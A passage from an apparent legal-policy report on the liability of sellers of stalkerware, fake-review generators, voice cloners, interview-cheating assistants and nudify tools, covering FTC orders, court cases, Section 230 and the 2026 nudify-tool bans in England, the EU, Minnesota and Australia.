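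In April 2010 the two sides agreed on a final order that let CyberSpy keep selling RemoteSpy if the program was no longer hidden. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010) requires a notice of at least 600 by 400 pixels that names the software, explains what it does and asks the computer's user to agree before installation. After installation, icons on the desktop and in the system tray must lead to an explanation of how to remove it. CyberSpy also had to make every existing copy stop working and uninstall itself within 30 days, which helped people who were already being monitored without knowing it.

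The order has a large exception that lets a customer who supplies the computer's administrator password turn off the notice and the icons. This makes sense for an office, where the employer owns the machines, but in a shared home the person who set up the family laptop usually knows its password too. The order would have stopped a stranger from emailing a disguised file, but it gave much less protection against a husband or wife. It also did not cover CyberSpy's other monitoring program, which customers installed directly on a computer and which gave no remote access to what it recorded.

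Retina-X Studios sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three phone monitoring apps, MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield. It marketed all three for monitoring children, and MobileSpy for monitoring employees as well. Its legal policies limited the apps to those purposes, but the FTC alleged that the company did nothing to check that customers complied and told them how to remove the app's icon from the monitored phone. The 2019 settlement required Retina-X and its owner, James Johns, to delete the data they had collected. It allowed them to sell monitoring apps again only to customers who declared that they would monitor their child, an employee, or another adult who had agreed in writing.

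The requirement that the phone show an icon with the app's name mattered more than the declaration, because anyone willing to spy on a partner is probably willing to make a false one. Only a parent or guardian could remove the icon, and only from a minor child's phone. The company also could not sell any app that required customers to bypass a phone's protections unless it took reasonable steps to ensure legitimate use.

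In 2021, the FTC banned Support King, the company behind SpyFone, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from offering, promoting, selling or advertising any surveillance app, service or business. The FTC (2021) also required them to delete the data they had collected illegally and to tell the owners of monitored devices that someone might have been watching them and that the devices might not be secure. It was the agency's second case against a stalkerware app and the first in which it imposed a ban instead of trying to make the product acceptable.

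The ban names Zuckerman personally, so he cannot close one company and open another in the same trade. Any other business he controls must have a security programme if it collects personal information online, and an outside assessor must examine that programme every two years. In March 2023, FTC staff told him he was in violation. His first assessor had relied on little more than the company's assurances but still found several deficiencies. In February 2024, a second assessor judged an improved programme adequate.

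In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order, or at least to exempt his new businesses from its reporting and audit requirements. He argued that SpyFone had closed, that his current work had nothing to do with surveillance, and that compliance cost him more than $100,000 a year. About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed the request, and the six in favour included one from Zuckerman himself and two from close friends. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Network to End Domestic Violence were among the opponents, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025).

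The FTC refused Zuckerman's request on 5 December 2025, by two votes to none. It reasoned that SpyFone's closure was the intended result of the ban, so it was not a change that could justify lifting it. It also found that his arguments contradicted each other. If his new businesses collected no personal data, compliance would cost very little, and if they did, he still needed the security programme. The assessments showed that they collected a great deal. The commissioners added that Zuckerman had failed to comply in three of the previous four years, which had probably increased his legal bills.

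### New York's settlement

States can act under their own laws. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated 16 of the companies through which Patrick Hinchy, who lived in Florida, had sold monitoring apps since 2011. SecurityWeek's *New York Attorney General Fines Vendor for Illegally Promoting Spyware* lists Auto Forward, Easy Spy, Highster Mobile and PhoneSpector among the products. In February 2023 Hinchy agreed to pay $410,000, change how the companies marketed the apps and inform the owners of targeted devices, according to The Record's *New York attorney general fines developer of stalking apps*.

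According to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Stalkerware maker fined in the US and required to notify victims*, the notices had to include links to help for domestic violence victims, including a national hotline. The links matter because a notice can be dangerous. Someone monitoring the phone may read it too, and may react as Kaspersky warns abusers can when a victim removes the software. A notice saying only that a phone "may not be secure" gives its owner too little warning of that risk.

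### What happened to the sellers

| Seller | Case | Payment | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSpy | FTC lawsuit, 2008; order, 2010 | None announced | Court halted sales; the order allowed a visible version |
| StealthGenie | Conviction, 2014 | $500,000 fine | Judge authorised the FBI to disable the site |
| Retina-X | FTC order, 2019 | None announced | Company had stopped sales in 2018, after a hacker's intrusions |
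| SpyFone | FTC order, 2021 | None announced | Closed; ban remains |
| Hinchy's companies | New York settlement, 2023 | $410,000 | At least two apps disappeared |
| pcTattletale | Conviction, 2026 | $5,000 fine and forfeiture | Closed in 2024, after a data breach |

Legal action has closed some of these products. The court stopped RemoteSpy's sales within weeks of the FTC's complaint, and StealthGenie's site was within an American judge's jurisdiction. Highster and PhoneSpector went offline some time after Hinchy settled. SC Media's *Operations of sanctioned stalkerware apps cease*, summarising TechCrunch's coverage, reports that their servers, domains and phone lines were all gone. The timing suggests that the settlement led to the shutdown, though the companies gave no explanation. They also seem unlikely to be able to notify any victims they had not yet reached.

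Hackers and embarrassment did more than legal action to end Retina-X's apps and pcTattletale. An intruder broke into Retina-X's cloud storage twice, and the company learned of the first intrusion only when a journalist called. It stopped selling its apps the year before the FTC announced a settlement. Fleming kept pcTattletale running for about 17 months after his arrest, while under federal investigation. In May 2024 a hacker defaced its website and published data from the service, which had 138,000 customers and stored more than 300 million screenshots. Malwarebytes reports that Amazon then locked the company's cloud account, and Fleming abandoned the product.

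A data breach is a bad way to shut down a stalkerware company because it exposes the spied-on person's messages and photos a second time, to strangers. It also doesn't reliably shut the company down. Researchers found pcTattletale's screenshots unprotected online in 2021, and the company kept operating for three more years.

It is harder to establish whether banned sellers return. The violations the FTC listed in 2025 concerned data security at Zuckerman's other businesses, and the agency did not accuse him of selling monitoring software again. But in 2022 TechCrunch reported links between Support King and a newer phone-monitoring service, SpyTrac. A ban on a named person works only if someone keeps checking what that person and his former developers are doing, and in this case a journalist found the connection.

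The penalties look small beside what the sellers could earn. Fleming told the court that he gained about 1,200 customers a year. If each paid the $99.99 that the undercover agent paid, his sales were roughly $120,000 a year, and his fine equaled about two weeks of sales. The leaked total of 138,000 customers implies far higher sales, although it may include people who only took a free trial. Hinchy's $410,000 penalty works out to about $34,000 for each year he had been in the business. Akbar's fine was heavier, equal to the price of 2,500 to 5,000 yearly subscriptions, but there is no public figure for how many he sold.

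The FTC orders cost the sellers the least at first, because the agency generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek a penalty when a company breaks an existing order, up to $43,280 per violation in SpyFone's case. The FTC had asked for CyberSpy's profits, but it settled based on the company's financial statements and kept the right to reopen the matter if they proved false. The FTC now has fewer ways to seek profits, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision used against CyberSpy doesn't allow courts to order defendants to give up money.

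Continuing obligations may deter more than fines. If Zuckerman's figure is right, compliance costs him at least 20 times as much each year as Fleming paid in total. The FTC said he had not backed the figure up, but his effort to escape the order suggests that he found it burdensome.

The wider market seems to have shrunk slightly. Galperin worked with the testing lab AV-Comparatives on a report that found 17 stalkerware products on sale in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. Enforcement, breaches and better detection may each have contributed, but a fall of three products is too small to separate their effects. The number of products is also a poor measure of how many people are monitored, since customers of a closed service can move to one of the remaining 17.

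### Which AI products these laws reach

Section 2512 covers AI products that secretly capture other people's communications. If a husband hides an app on his wife's phone that uses AI to transcribe and summarise her calls, the app's seller is in the same position as StealthGenie's, because the transcription makes no legal difference. A recorder disguised as jewellery would resemble the cuff-link microphones that Congress had in mind in 1968. A meeting tool that makes its presence clear to everyone on the call is different, because its design doesn't depend on secrecy.

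Many courts treat copying as interception only when it happens while a message is in transit, so an interception charge fits software that captures a call live better than a tool that later searches a stored archive. The FTC's power over unfair practices has no such limit and could be used against a hidden app that only tracks location or copies old messages.

Image generators fall outside the interception law. A nudify tool works from a photograph its user already has, so there is no communication to intercept, and prosecutors can't use section 2512 however openly the seller advertises. States are trying other laws. Johnson (2026) reports in *Virginia, Oregon hit SpaceX with fresh lawsuits over Grok-created CSAM* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) that the two states' attorneys general sued SpaceX and Elon Musk in November 2026 over fake nudes made with Grok. They allege that weak safeguards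 were a primary selling point.

The unfairness test would suit a nudify tool better. The woman in the picture suffers a serious injury, she can't avoid it without removing every photo of herself from the internet, and the benefit to anyone else is slight. The FTC's stalkerware cases support counting her as a consumer even though she bought nothing. A general image editor would be a closer case because it has many honest uses and the FTC would have to show that the seller neglected reasonable precautions.

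Hidden assistants are the hardest products to reach with wiretap law. A program that reads a coding question from the candidate's own screen and displays an answer doesn't intercept anyone's communications. One that also listens to the interview picks up another person's words, but federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation without telling the others. Some states require everyone's consent.

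Unfairness is also a poor fit for tools that help job candidates deceive interviewers. An employer who hires the wrong person loses money, and an honest candidate loses a job, but neither injury is as direct as a stalker reading someone's messages. Interviewers can also partly protect themselves by meeting candidates in person, while a phone's owner can't guard against an app she doesn't know is there.

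## Holding toolmakers liable for what customers do

A stalkerware company takes part in the spying because its servers receive the stolen messages. But the maker of a review generator, voice cloner or face-swap program may only sell the tool, which a customer then uses to deceive someone the seller has never heard of. Regulators and victims have tried several legal theories to hold these sellers liable, and most depend on how much the seller knew about a particular misuse.

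### Rytr and the tools of deception

The doctrine of means and instrumentalities goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A clothing company had put false wool labels on its goods. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought from it knew the truth. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the retailers the means of defrauding shoppers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes how the FTC later used the doctrine against suppliers of mislabelled art and makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries.

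In September 2024 the FTC applied the doctrine to Rytr, whose writing assistant had 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots. Rytr had added one for testimonials and reviews in April 2021. A subscriber typed some keywords or a product's name, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. An unlimited subscription cost $29 a month. The FTC argued that the drafts contained invented details that made them almost certainly false for anyone who posted them. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100.

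The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and, separately, with an unfair practice. Rytr settled. Under the terms described in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company could no longer sell or advertise any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It paid nothing and kept its other tools, and it had already withdrawn the review feature.

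Supporters of the case argued that the feature had hardly any honest customers. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, told the FTC that people have no financial reason to pay for help with their own honest reviews, and that Rytr aimed its marketing at companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. The usage figures support this. Even if every request produced three drafts, a subscriber with 10,000 drafts would have asked for more than 3,300 reviews, and few people have honest opinions about that many purchases.

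The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected mainly that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak also thought that an inaccurate draft could help an honest reviewer. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read a draft that mentioned shedding, remember that their own dog was shedding more, and correct the text to warn other buyers.

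Ferguson wrote that people can also use pencils, word processors and billboards to deceive, and that nobody thinks selling them is illegal. He relied on the Supreme Court's decision on the Betamax recorder and warned that the FTC's theory would threaten free speech, because it could also apply to Microsoft Word. But he accepted that the FTC can act against a product with no reasonable use except deception, and against a seller that knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the evidence had shown that the review tool had almost no legitimate use.

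The comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil doesn't make up facts about a product. The objection about evidence is much stronger. The FTC had Rytr's records of heavy users, some of them apparently businesses, and it would have answered most of the dissenters' objections about harm if it had found a few reviews on a shopping site that matched Rytr's output.

The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024 with a term of 20 years, but it lasted about a year. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. By then the Commission had two members, Mark Meador and Ferguson, who had become chairman. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the decision as the FTC's first action under the plan.

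The FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order was unusual. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC has reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it. The advocacy group Consumer Federation of America called the decision a pardon in its *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025).

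The commissioners did not abandon the doctrine. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they listed three situations in which it may still apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person receiving the product will use it to violate the FTC Act.

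They found that Rytr fitted none of these descriptions. It had written no deceptive marketing itself, its tool could produce an editable first draft of an honest review, and thousands of drafts did not show that Rytr knew anyone was publishing fakes. They also rejected the unfairness charge, because the complaint identified no injury and gave no evidence for its claim that the tool had little legitimate use.

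This is a demanding reading of "reason to know". If 10,000 drafts from one account are not enough, the FTC will need something closer to the support emails in the pcTattletale case, in which customers said what they were planning. This reading also gives a company that never checks where its output goes a better defence than one that checks and finds fakes.

The FTC could probably still act against stalkerware. Seventeen days before they released Rytr from its consent order, the same two commissioners refused to lift the ban on SpyFone's chief executive. In that case the FTC had evidence of both the concealment and the injury, so it didn't have to guess at either.

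The doctrine also applies only if the customer's own conduct violates the FTC Act, which covers unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. A shop that posts fake reviews clearly meets this test. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate is not engaged in commerce, and neither, in any ordinary sense, is a husband who reads his wife's messages. The FTC did use the doctrine against CyberSpy, but that case settled. An unfairness claim against the seller avoids the problem because it concerns the seller's own practice.

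The set-aside reflects the view of one Commission, and no court has endorsed it, so a later Commission could return to the 2024 theory. State attorneys general can also bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and Hogan Lovells expects that more of them may do so. The FTC has turned to the users of such tools. On the day it set aside the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule against fake reviews.

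### The impersonation rule

The FTC had also tried to write toolmaker liability into a rule. Its impersonation rule, published in March 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business. A rule gives the agency more power than the FTC Act alone because the agency can seek penalties and refunds for a first offence.

A 2022 draft would also have banned supplying others with the means of impersonation. Many commenters objected that this could make a company liable for a scam it knew nothing about, and the FTC dropped the clause from the final rule. The day it issued that rule, it proposed a narrower clause covering suppliers of goods or services who knew or had reason to know that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. It also proposed banning impersonation of private individuals. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that voice cloning had made this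 protection more urgent.

A notice in the Federal Register (2024) summarises the objections. Three technology trade groups thought the new clause would oblige companies to police misuse and would discourage useful tools that fraudsters might abuse. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, said the FTC had not found any case of a supplier passing on a false representation. Andreessen Horowitz, which later invested in Cluely, supported protecting individuals but opposed holding suppliers liable for misuse they had reason to know about. It also disputed the FTC's claim that compliance would cost nothing.

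In December 2024 the FTC decided "not to proceed" with the toolmaker clause "at this time", giving no reason beyond "further consideration". The change of administration can't explain the decision on its own, because Khan's majority was still in charge and had made the Rytr order final only ten days before the notice appeared.

The FTC has not revived the clause. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings, and in September FTC (2026) asked the public whether to update the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that search engines, social media and marketplaces "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate.

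The FTC is now considering whether its impersonation rule should cover firms that carry a scammer's advertisements, but the rule still doesn't cover the firm that sold the voice clone. Its title still mentions only government and businesses, which suggests that the FTC hasn't finished extending it to individuals either. A caller who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father commits fraud under other laws, but the impersonation rule doesn't seem to cover the call.

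### Knowing help

Victims can sue for aiding and abetting, an older and broader form of liability, without waiting for a regulator. Under the usual American rule, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knows that the other's conduct breaches a duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the Supreme Court's main recent explanation of how much a company must know to be liable for aiding someone else's wrongdoing. On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and Islamic State claimed the attack. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting on their platforms and had done too little about it.

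All nine justices rejected the claim. The companies knew about the group in general, but they treated its supporters like any other users, and the family could not connect the companies' services to this attack. Justice Thomas wrote that a defendant must have consciously and culpably participated in the wrong in a way that helped it succeed. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

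In *Taamneh*, the Court drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision that held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a break-in. She had not been there, but for years she had kept the accounts for a business that sold stolen goods. The Court also left room for liability when a supplier sells unusually dangerous goods or deals with a wrongdoer in an unusual way.

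A dedicated nudify site has more in common with the burglar's partner than with Twitter, because it makes the image itself from a particular woman's photograph and has almost no honest uses. A company that hosts a general image model is closer to Twitter. Voice-cloning services fall in between. If a bank warns a service that one of its accounts is cloning the voices of the bank's customers, and the service keeps that account open, it has specific knowledge of the misuse.

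California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, builds on that idea. Victims of fake sexual images in the state could already sue the people who made and shared them. The new law also covers anyone who knowingly facilitates or aids that conduct. It presumes a firm knows if the firm receives evidence that it is providing a service a nudify operator needs to keep running, and doesn't stop within 30 days. A victim can claim up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and public prosecutors can sue too.

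The presumption removes the difficulty that defeated the family in *Taamneh* and, in federal copyright law, the music companies in *Cox*. A victim must prove only that the firm received the evidence and continued the service, which doesn't require the firm's internal emails. But each notice covers only one operator, so a web host can drop the site it was warned about and unknowingly accept the same people under a new name the next day. The 30 days then start again when somebody notices.

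### Suing the services themselves

A claimant can avoid most of these arguments about secondary liability by suing a service over what it does itself. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, did this in August 2024 when he sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. California's unfair competition law lets government lawyers sue over any unlawful business practice, so the city could rely on violations of state and federal laws on fake pornography, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It did not have to show that any customer or viewer had been misled.

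By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. One company, Briver, had agreed to stay out of the business permanently and pay $100,000, the only payment the city had announced by then. Other defendants were in Estonia and the United Kingdom, where an American court's judgment is harder to collect.

The result is good for a single city's lawsuit, but 16 sites is less than a tenth of the number the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted in March 2026. A site that blocks Californians also remains open to everyone else and to a classmate who hides his location.

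Victims have more trouble than a city does, partly because they first have to find the defendant. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, a nudify service. She says boys at her school used it on her photographs when she was 14, and she is asking the court to make the company delete the images and shut the service down. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers, from a clinic at Yale Law School, believe its operators are in Belarus. Even delivering the court papers was slow. If the defendant never appears, she can ask for a default judgment, but a court order can't close a server in Belarus. The order may be more useful for persuading firms in other countries to stop providing what the service depends on.

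xAI, which owns Grok, is easy to find and can pay damages. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued the company in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her, arguing that the product was unreasonably dangerous and a public nuisance. xAI responded with its own suit in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring their claims. Suing over a general product is awkward because the woman in the picture may also have an account, and the company can then treat her as a customer bound by its terms.

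According to Johnson, other suits include class actions by people depicted in the images and a case in which victims of past child abuse allege that xAI trained Grok partly on real abuse material.

The suits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026 go furthest in treating a general product as if it were built for wrongdoing. The states allege that other AI companies already had safeguards against fake nudes, and that Grok's owners removed such safeguards to win users and promoted a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. They cite Musk's posts, including altered pictures of himself in a bikini and jokes about the undressing feature, as evidence that he knew what people were doing with it. The states want the court to stop the company from advertising or profiting from these capabilities, impose civil penalties and order restitution for victims.

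Both cases rest on consumer statutes that deal mainly with misleading customers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the companies falsely told consumers they were protected from abuse. Oregon adds that the company failed to disclose known defects and used unconscionable tactics in distributing Grok.

These allegations are in some tension. If weak safeguards were a selling point, many users knew about them and got what they wanted, as stalkerware customers do. The states will probably have to show that the company told people looking for nudity one thing and everyone else another. Parents who let their children use X, or women who posted their pictures there, could then be the consumers it misled. Restitution may be even harder to win, because these statutes usually return money to people who paid it, and a woman whom strangers digitally undressed with Grok has lost something other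 than money. The cases are too new to have produced a ruling.

### Section 230

Most online companies that face such claims will cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the victim can sue the user but not the website. The protection does not cover content that the company is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

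The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the main test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A site loses its Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Providing a neutral tool, such as a blank comment box, does not count. But Roommates.com required its users to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings, so the court found that it had helped create the alleged discrimination.

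A nudify tool does badly under this test because the user supplies a lawful photograph of a clothed woman and the tool adds the naked body that makes the result unlawful. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not protect what an AI system writes itself. The same reasoning would apply to a cloned voice or an invented review.

A defendant's best reply is that the user gave the instruction and the software only carried it out. That argument is more persuasive for an image editor that follows a detailed request than for a site with one button. The Rytr decision is in tension with Section 230 on this point. The commissioners treated the software as the customer's writing tool, and a company that won on the same argument under Section 230 would have some chance of immunity.

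X's legal position on fake nudes is mixed. Section 230 protects it from most claims when a user posts an image made elsewhere, but when somebody asked Grok for such a picture and the chatbot replied with it in public, the company's own system made and published the image.

Claims about a product's design can also avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead because it concerned how Snap had built its app and did not depend on anything a user had published.

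Courts don't always accept this argument. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand strangers came looking for sex at his home and workplace. He argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way of blocking an impersonator. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted. Judging from the cases, a third party seems to have a better chance of success if the dangerous feature does harm without anyone else's message, as hidden recording and automatic undressing do.

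Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, so it didn't block the prosecutions of StealthGenie's and pcTattletale's owners. It also doesn't limit the federal wiretap statute or similar state laws. Intermediaries have a stronger Section 230 defence than toolmakers. An app store or web host that a victim sues under AB 621 can argue that someone else's service made the image. A court would then have to decide whether the claim treats the firm as a publisher or as a supplier that ignored a warning.

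### Who could sue over a hidden assistant

Section 230 is a minor obstacle for claims against a company like Cluely, because the company's own software writes the answers. The bigger difficulty is finding someone who has suffered a legal wrong and a loss that a court can measure. The FTC's means-and-instrumentalities doctrine doesn't help with interview cheating. A candidate who cheats probably isn't violating the FTC Act, though a salesperson who uses the tool to bluff a customer might be.

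An employer has the most obvious claim. A candidate who passes off the software's answers as her own may be committing fraud, and the employer relies on those answers when it hires her. Its losses are the costs of recruiting and replacing her and the salary it paid for poor work. The seller could be liable for aiding the fraud, and Cluely's slogan is unusually good evidence of encouragement.

*Taamneh* makes it harder to prove knowledge, because the seller knows that customers cheat but not that a particular customer is deceiving a particular employer. The employer could answer that the software listens to the interview and writes the replies live, so the seller is much more closely involved than Twitter was. A judge may still doubt that a company knows everything its servers process. The employer has also lost very little if the new employee turns out to be competent. Most American employers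 can dismiss an employee who cheated, which is cheaper than suing.

A university could argue that the seller induced students to break their agreement to follow its exam rules. It would have to show that the seller knew about such agreements and intended students to break them, and the seller's marketing would help prove both. The university's measurable loss is small, mainly staff time spent investigating and rerunning an exam. Damage to the reputation of its degrees is probably the more serious harm, but nobody can say how much of it one product caused.

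Testing companies may have a better claim than universities because they spend money writing questions and have to replace those that leak. If an AI assistant captures the screen and sends a copyrighted question to its server, the testing company can allege copyright infringement as well as cheating. The assistant's seller would probably argue that a brief copy made to produce an answer is fair use.

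The rival candidate who lost the job has suffered the clearest unfairness but has the weakest case. She would have to prove that the employer would otherwise have chosen her, possibly over dozens of other applicants. This is easier to prove for an exam that passes a fixed number of people, because the organisers can identify the first person below the cutoff. Federal false-advertising law would not help her, because the Supreme Court has limited it to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales. An honest interview-coaching company might qualify, but it would have to identify a false statement by the seller, which openly advertised a tool for cheating.

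## Writing a ban on the tool itself

A legislature can avoid the difficulties of suing a toolmaker under existing law by banning the product itself. In 2026, laws aimed at nudify tools took effect in England and Wales, Minnesota, the European Union and Australia. Legislators in each place had to decide how to define the tool, what the seller must know or intend, who is liable, which uses to exempt and how to deal with sellers abroad.

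### Laws on images and laws on tools

Most earlier laws on fake nudes punish the person who makes or posts the image. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A nudify site that creates an image and gives it privately to a customer doesn't break this law. In England and Wales, creating or commissioning a fake intimate image without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026. According to BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on 'Deepfakes' Creation*, prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker wanted to humiliate anyone.

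Image laws usually help only after someone has made the picture and the person in it has found out. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found that 50 members, 46 of them women, were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait. A takedown rule for fake images does not cover a gateway page that contains none.

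The four tool laws of 2026 try to act earlier.

| | England and Wales | European Union | Minnesota | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 29 June | 2 December | 1 August | By early December |
| Which tools | Those that a reasonable person would think the supplier offers for making fake intimate images | Those intended for it, or foreseeably capable of it without adequate safeguards | Those that make realistic nudes without real skill from the user | Those predominantly designed or used for it |
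| Main targets | Makers and suppliers | Providers and professional users | Owners, operators and advertisers | Apps and websites |
| Main sanction | Up to three years in prison | Up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use | Removal and blocking notices |

### Defining the tool

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". The court decides the purpose by asking whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied it for that use. The kind of evidence that convicted pcTattletale's founder, such as advertising banners and replies to customers, would therefore be useful here too.

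Minnesota's ban does not depend on a service's purpose. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a service "nudifies" a picture if it adds an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the identifiable person in the image. The ban applies equally to a general chatbot that does this and a dedicated site.

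The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans a system on either of two grounds. A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also may not offer a system with another purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, after the Grok scandal.

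Australia chose the narrowest definition. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can issue removal and blocking notices for services "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

Whether a ban would have covered Grok as it worked in early January 2026 depends on the ban's wording. Minnesota's definition would have covered it, and so would the EU's second ground, because users could undress women with a short public request and the safeguards plainly failed. The Australian notices would not have applied, because most people used Grok for other things. An English jury would have had to decide whether a reasonable person would think xAI supplied a general chatbot for undressing women, and the "spicy mode" would have been important evidence.

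The drafters also had to deal with pictures that fool nobody, like many of those on 4chan and X. Under the preamble to the EU regulation, a depiction is realistic if it portrays the person's face, voice or body credibly, however implausible the setting. Minnesota's test depends on what a reasonable person would believe about the image, so a defendant could argue that a picture with a large "AI-generated" label doesn't meet it. The argument is weak because the definition concerns the realism of the image itself, but a few more words in the statute would have prevented it.

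Laws on voice and likeness tools use a purpose test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue anyone who makes available software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A model trained to sing like one recording artist fits that description. A general voice-cloning service copies whatever voice the customer uploads, often with permission, so its operator can argue that unauthorised copying is not its main function. The federal NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in April 2025, would follow the three grounds of the anti-circumvention rule (design, lack of other use and marketing), but only for tools aimed at specifically identified individuals. Neither text would do much about a service used to fake a call from somebody's daughter, because its operators probably don't know of her and didn't build it to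 copy her voice in particular.

Stalkerware is most naturally defined by its concealment. In September 2025 the Australian government announced that it would restrict access to nudify apps and undetectable stalking tools, though Telecompaper's account of the new powers covers only the nudify services. A ban on undetectable monitoring would be easier to apply than a ban on "stalking apps", because an investigator can install the software and see whether it gives the phone's owner any notice. It would also still allow a parental app that displays an icon.

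### What the seller has to know

The English offence, unlike the American one in section 2512, does not depend on what the seller knew or thought. Disclaimers therefore give sellers almost no protection, but a seller could also go to prison for three years because of the impression other people formed of the product. The Act balances this with a defence for defendants who prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use on people who hadn't consented. Asking users to tick a box confirming consent would probably not be enough, since anyone willing to make a fake nude of a classmate would also be willing to lie about consent.

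In the EU, a company's safeguards matter more than its state of mind. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, refusing certain requests, filtering the output and detecting abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Some users will always find a way round a filter, and Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that this is true of OpenAI's and Google's. When that happens, the company has not automatically broken the law, but it must correct any misuse it observes or that others report.

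Minnesota's statute doesn't require knowledge and has no defence for companies with good safeguards. A company could argue that it doesn't "allow" a use it tried to block, but the statute doesn't define that word. California's AB 621 takes a middle course by presuming that a supplier knows once it has received evidence.

### Who is liable

All four laws cover the operator of a dedicated nudify site, but they differ on who else is liable. In England and Wales, a web host commits no offence if it didn't know it was storing a nudify tool and promptly removes the tool once it finds out. A host that learns of the tool and does nothing loses this protection, which is close to the rule the music companies sought for internet providers in *Cox* and didn't get. The Act also makes directors and managers personally liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it, so closing the company won't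 protect them.

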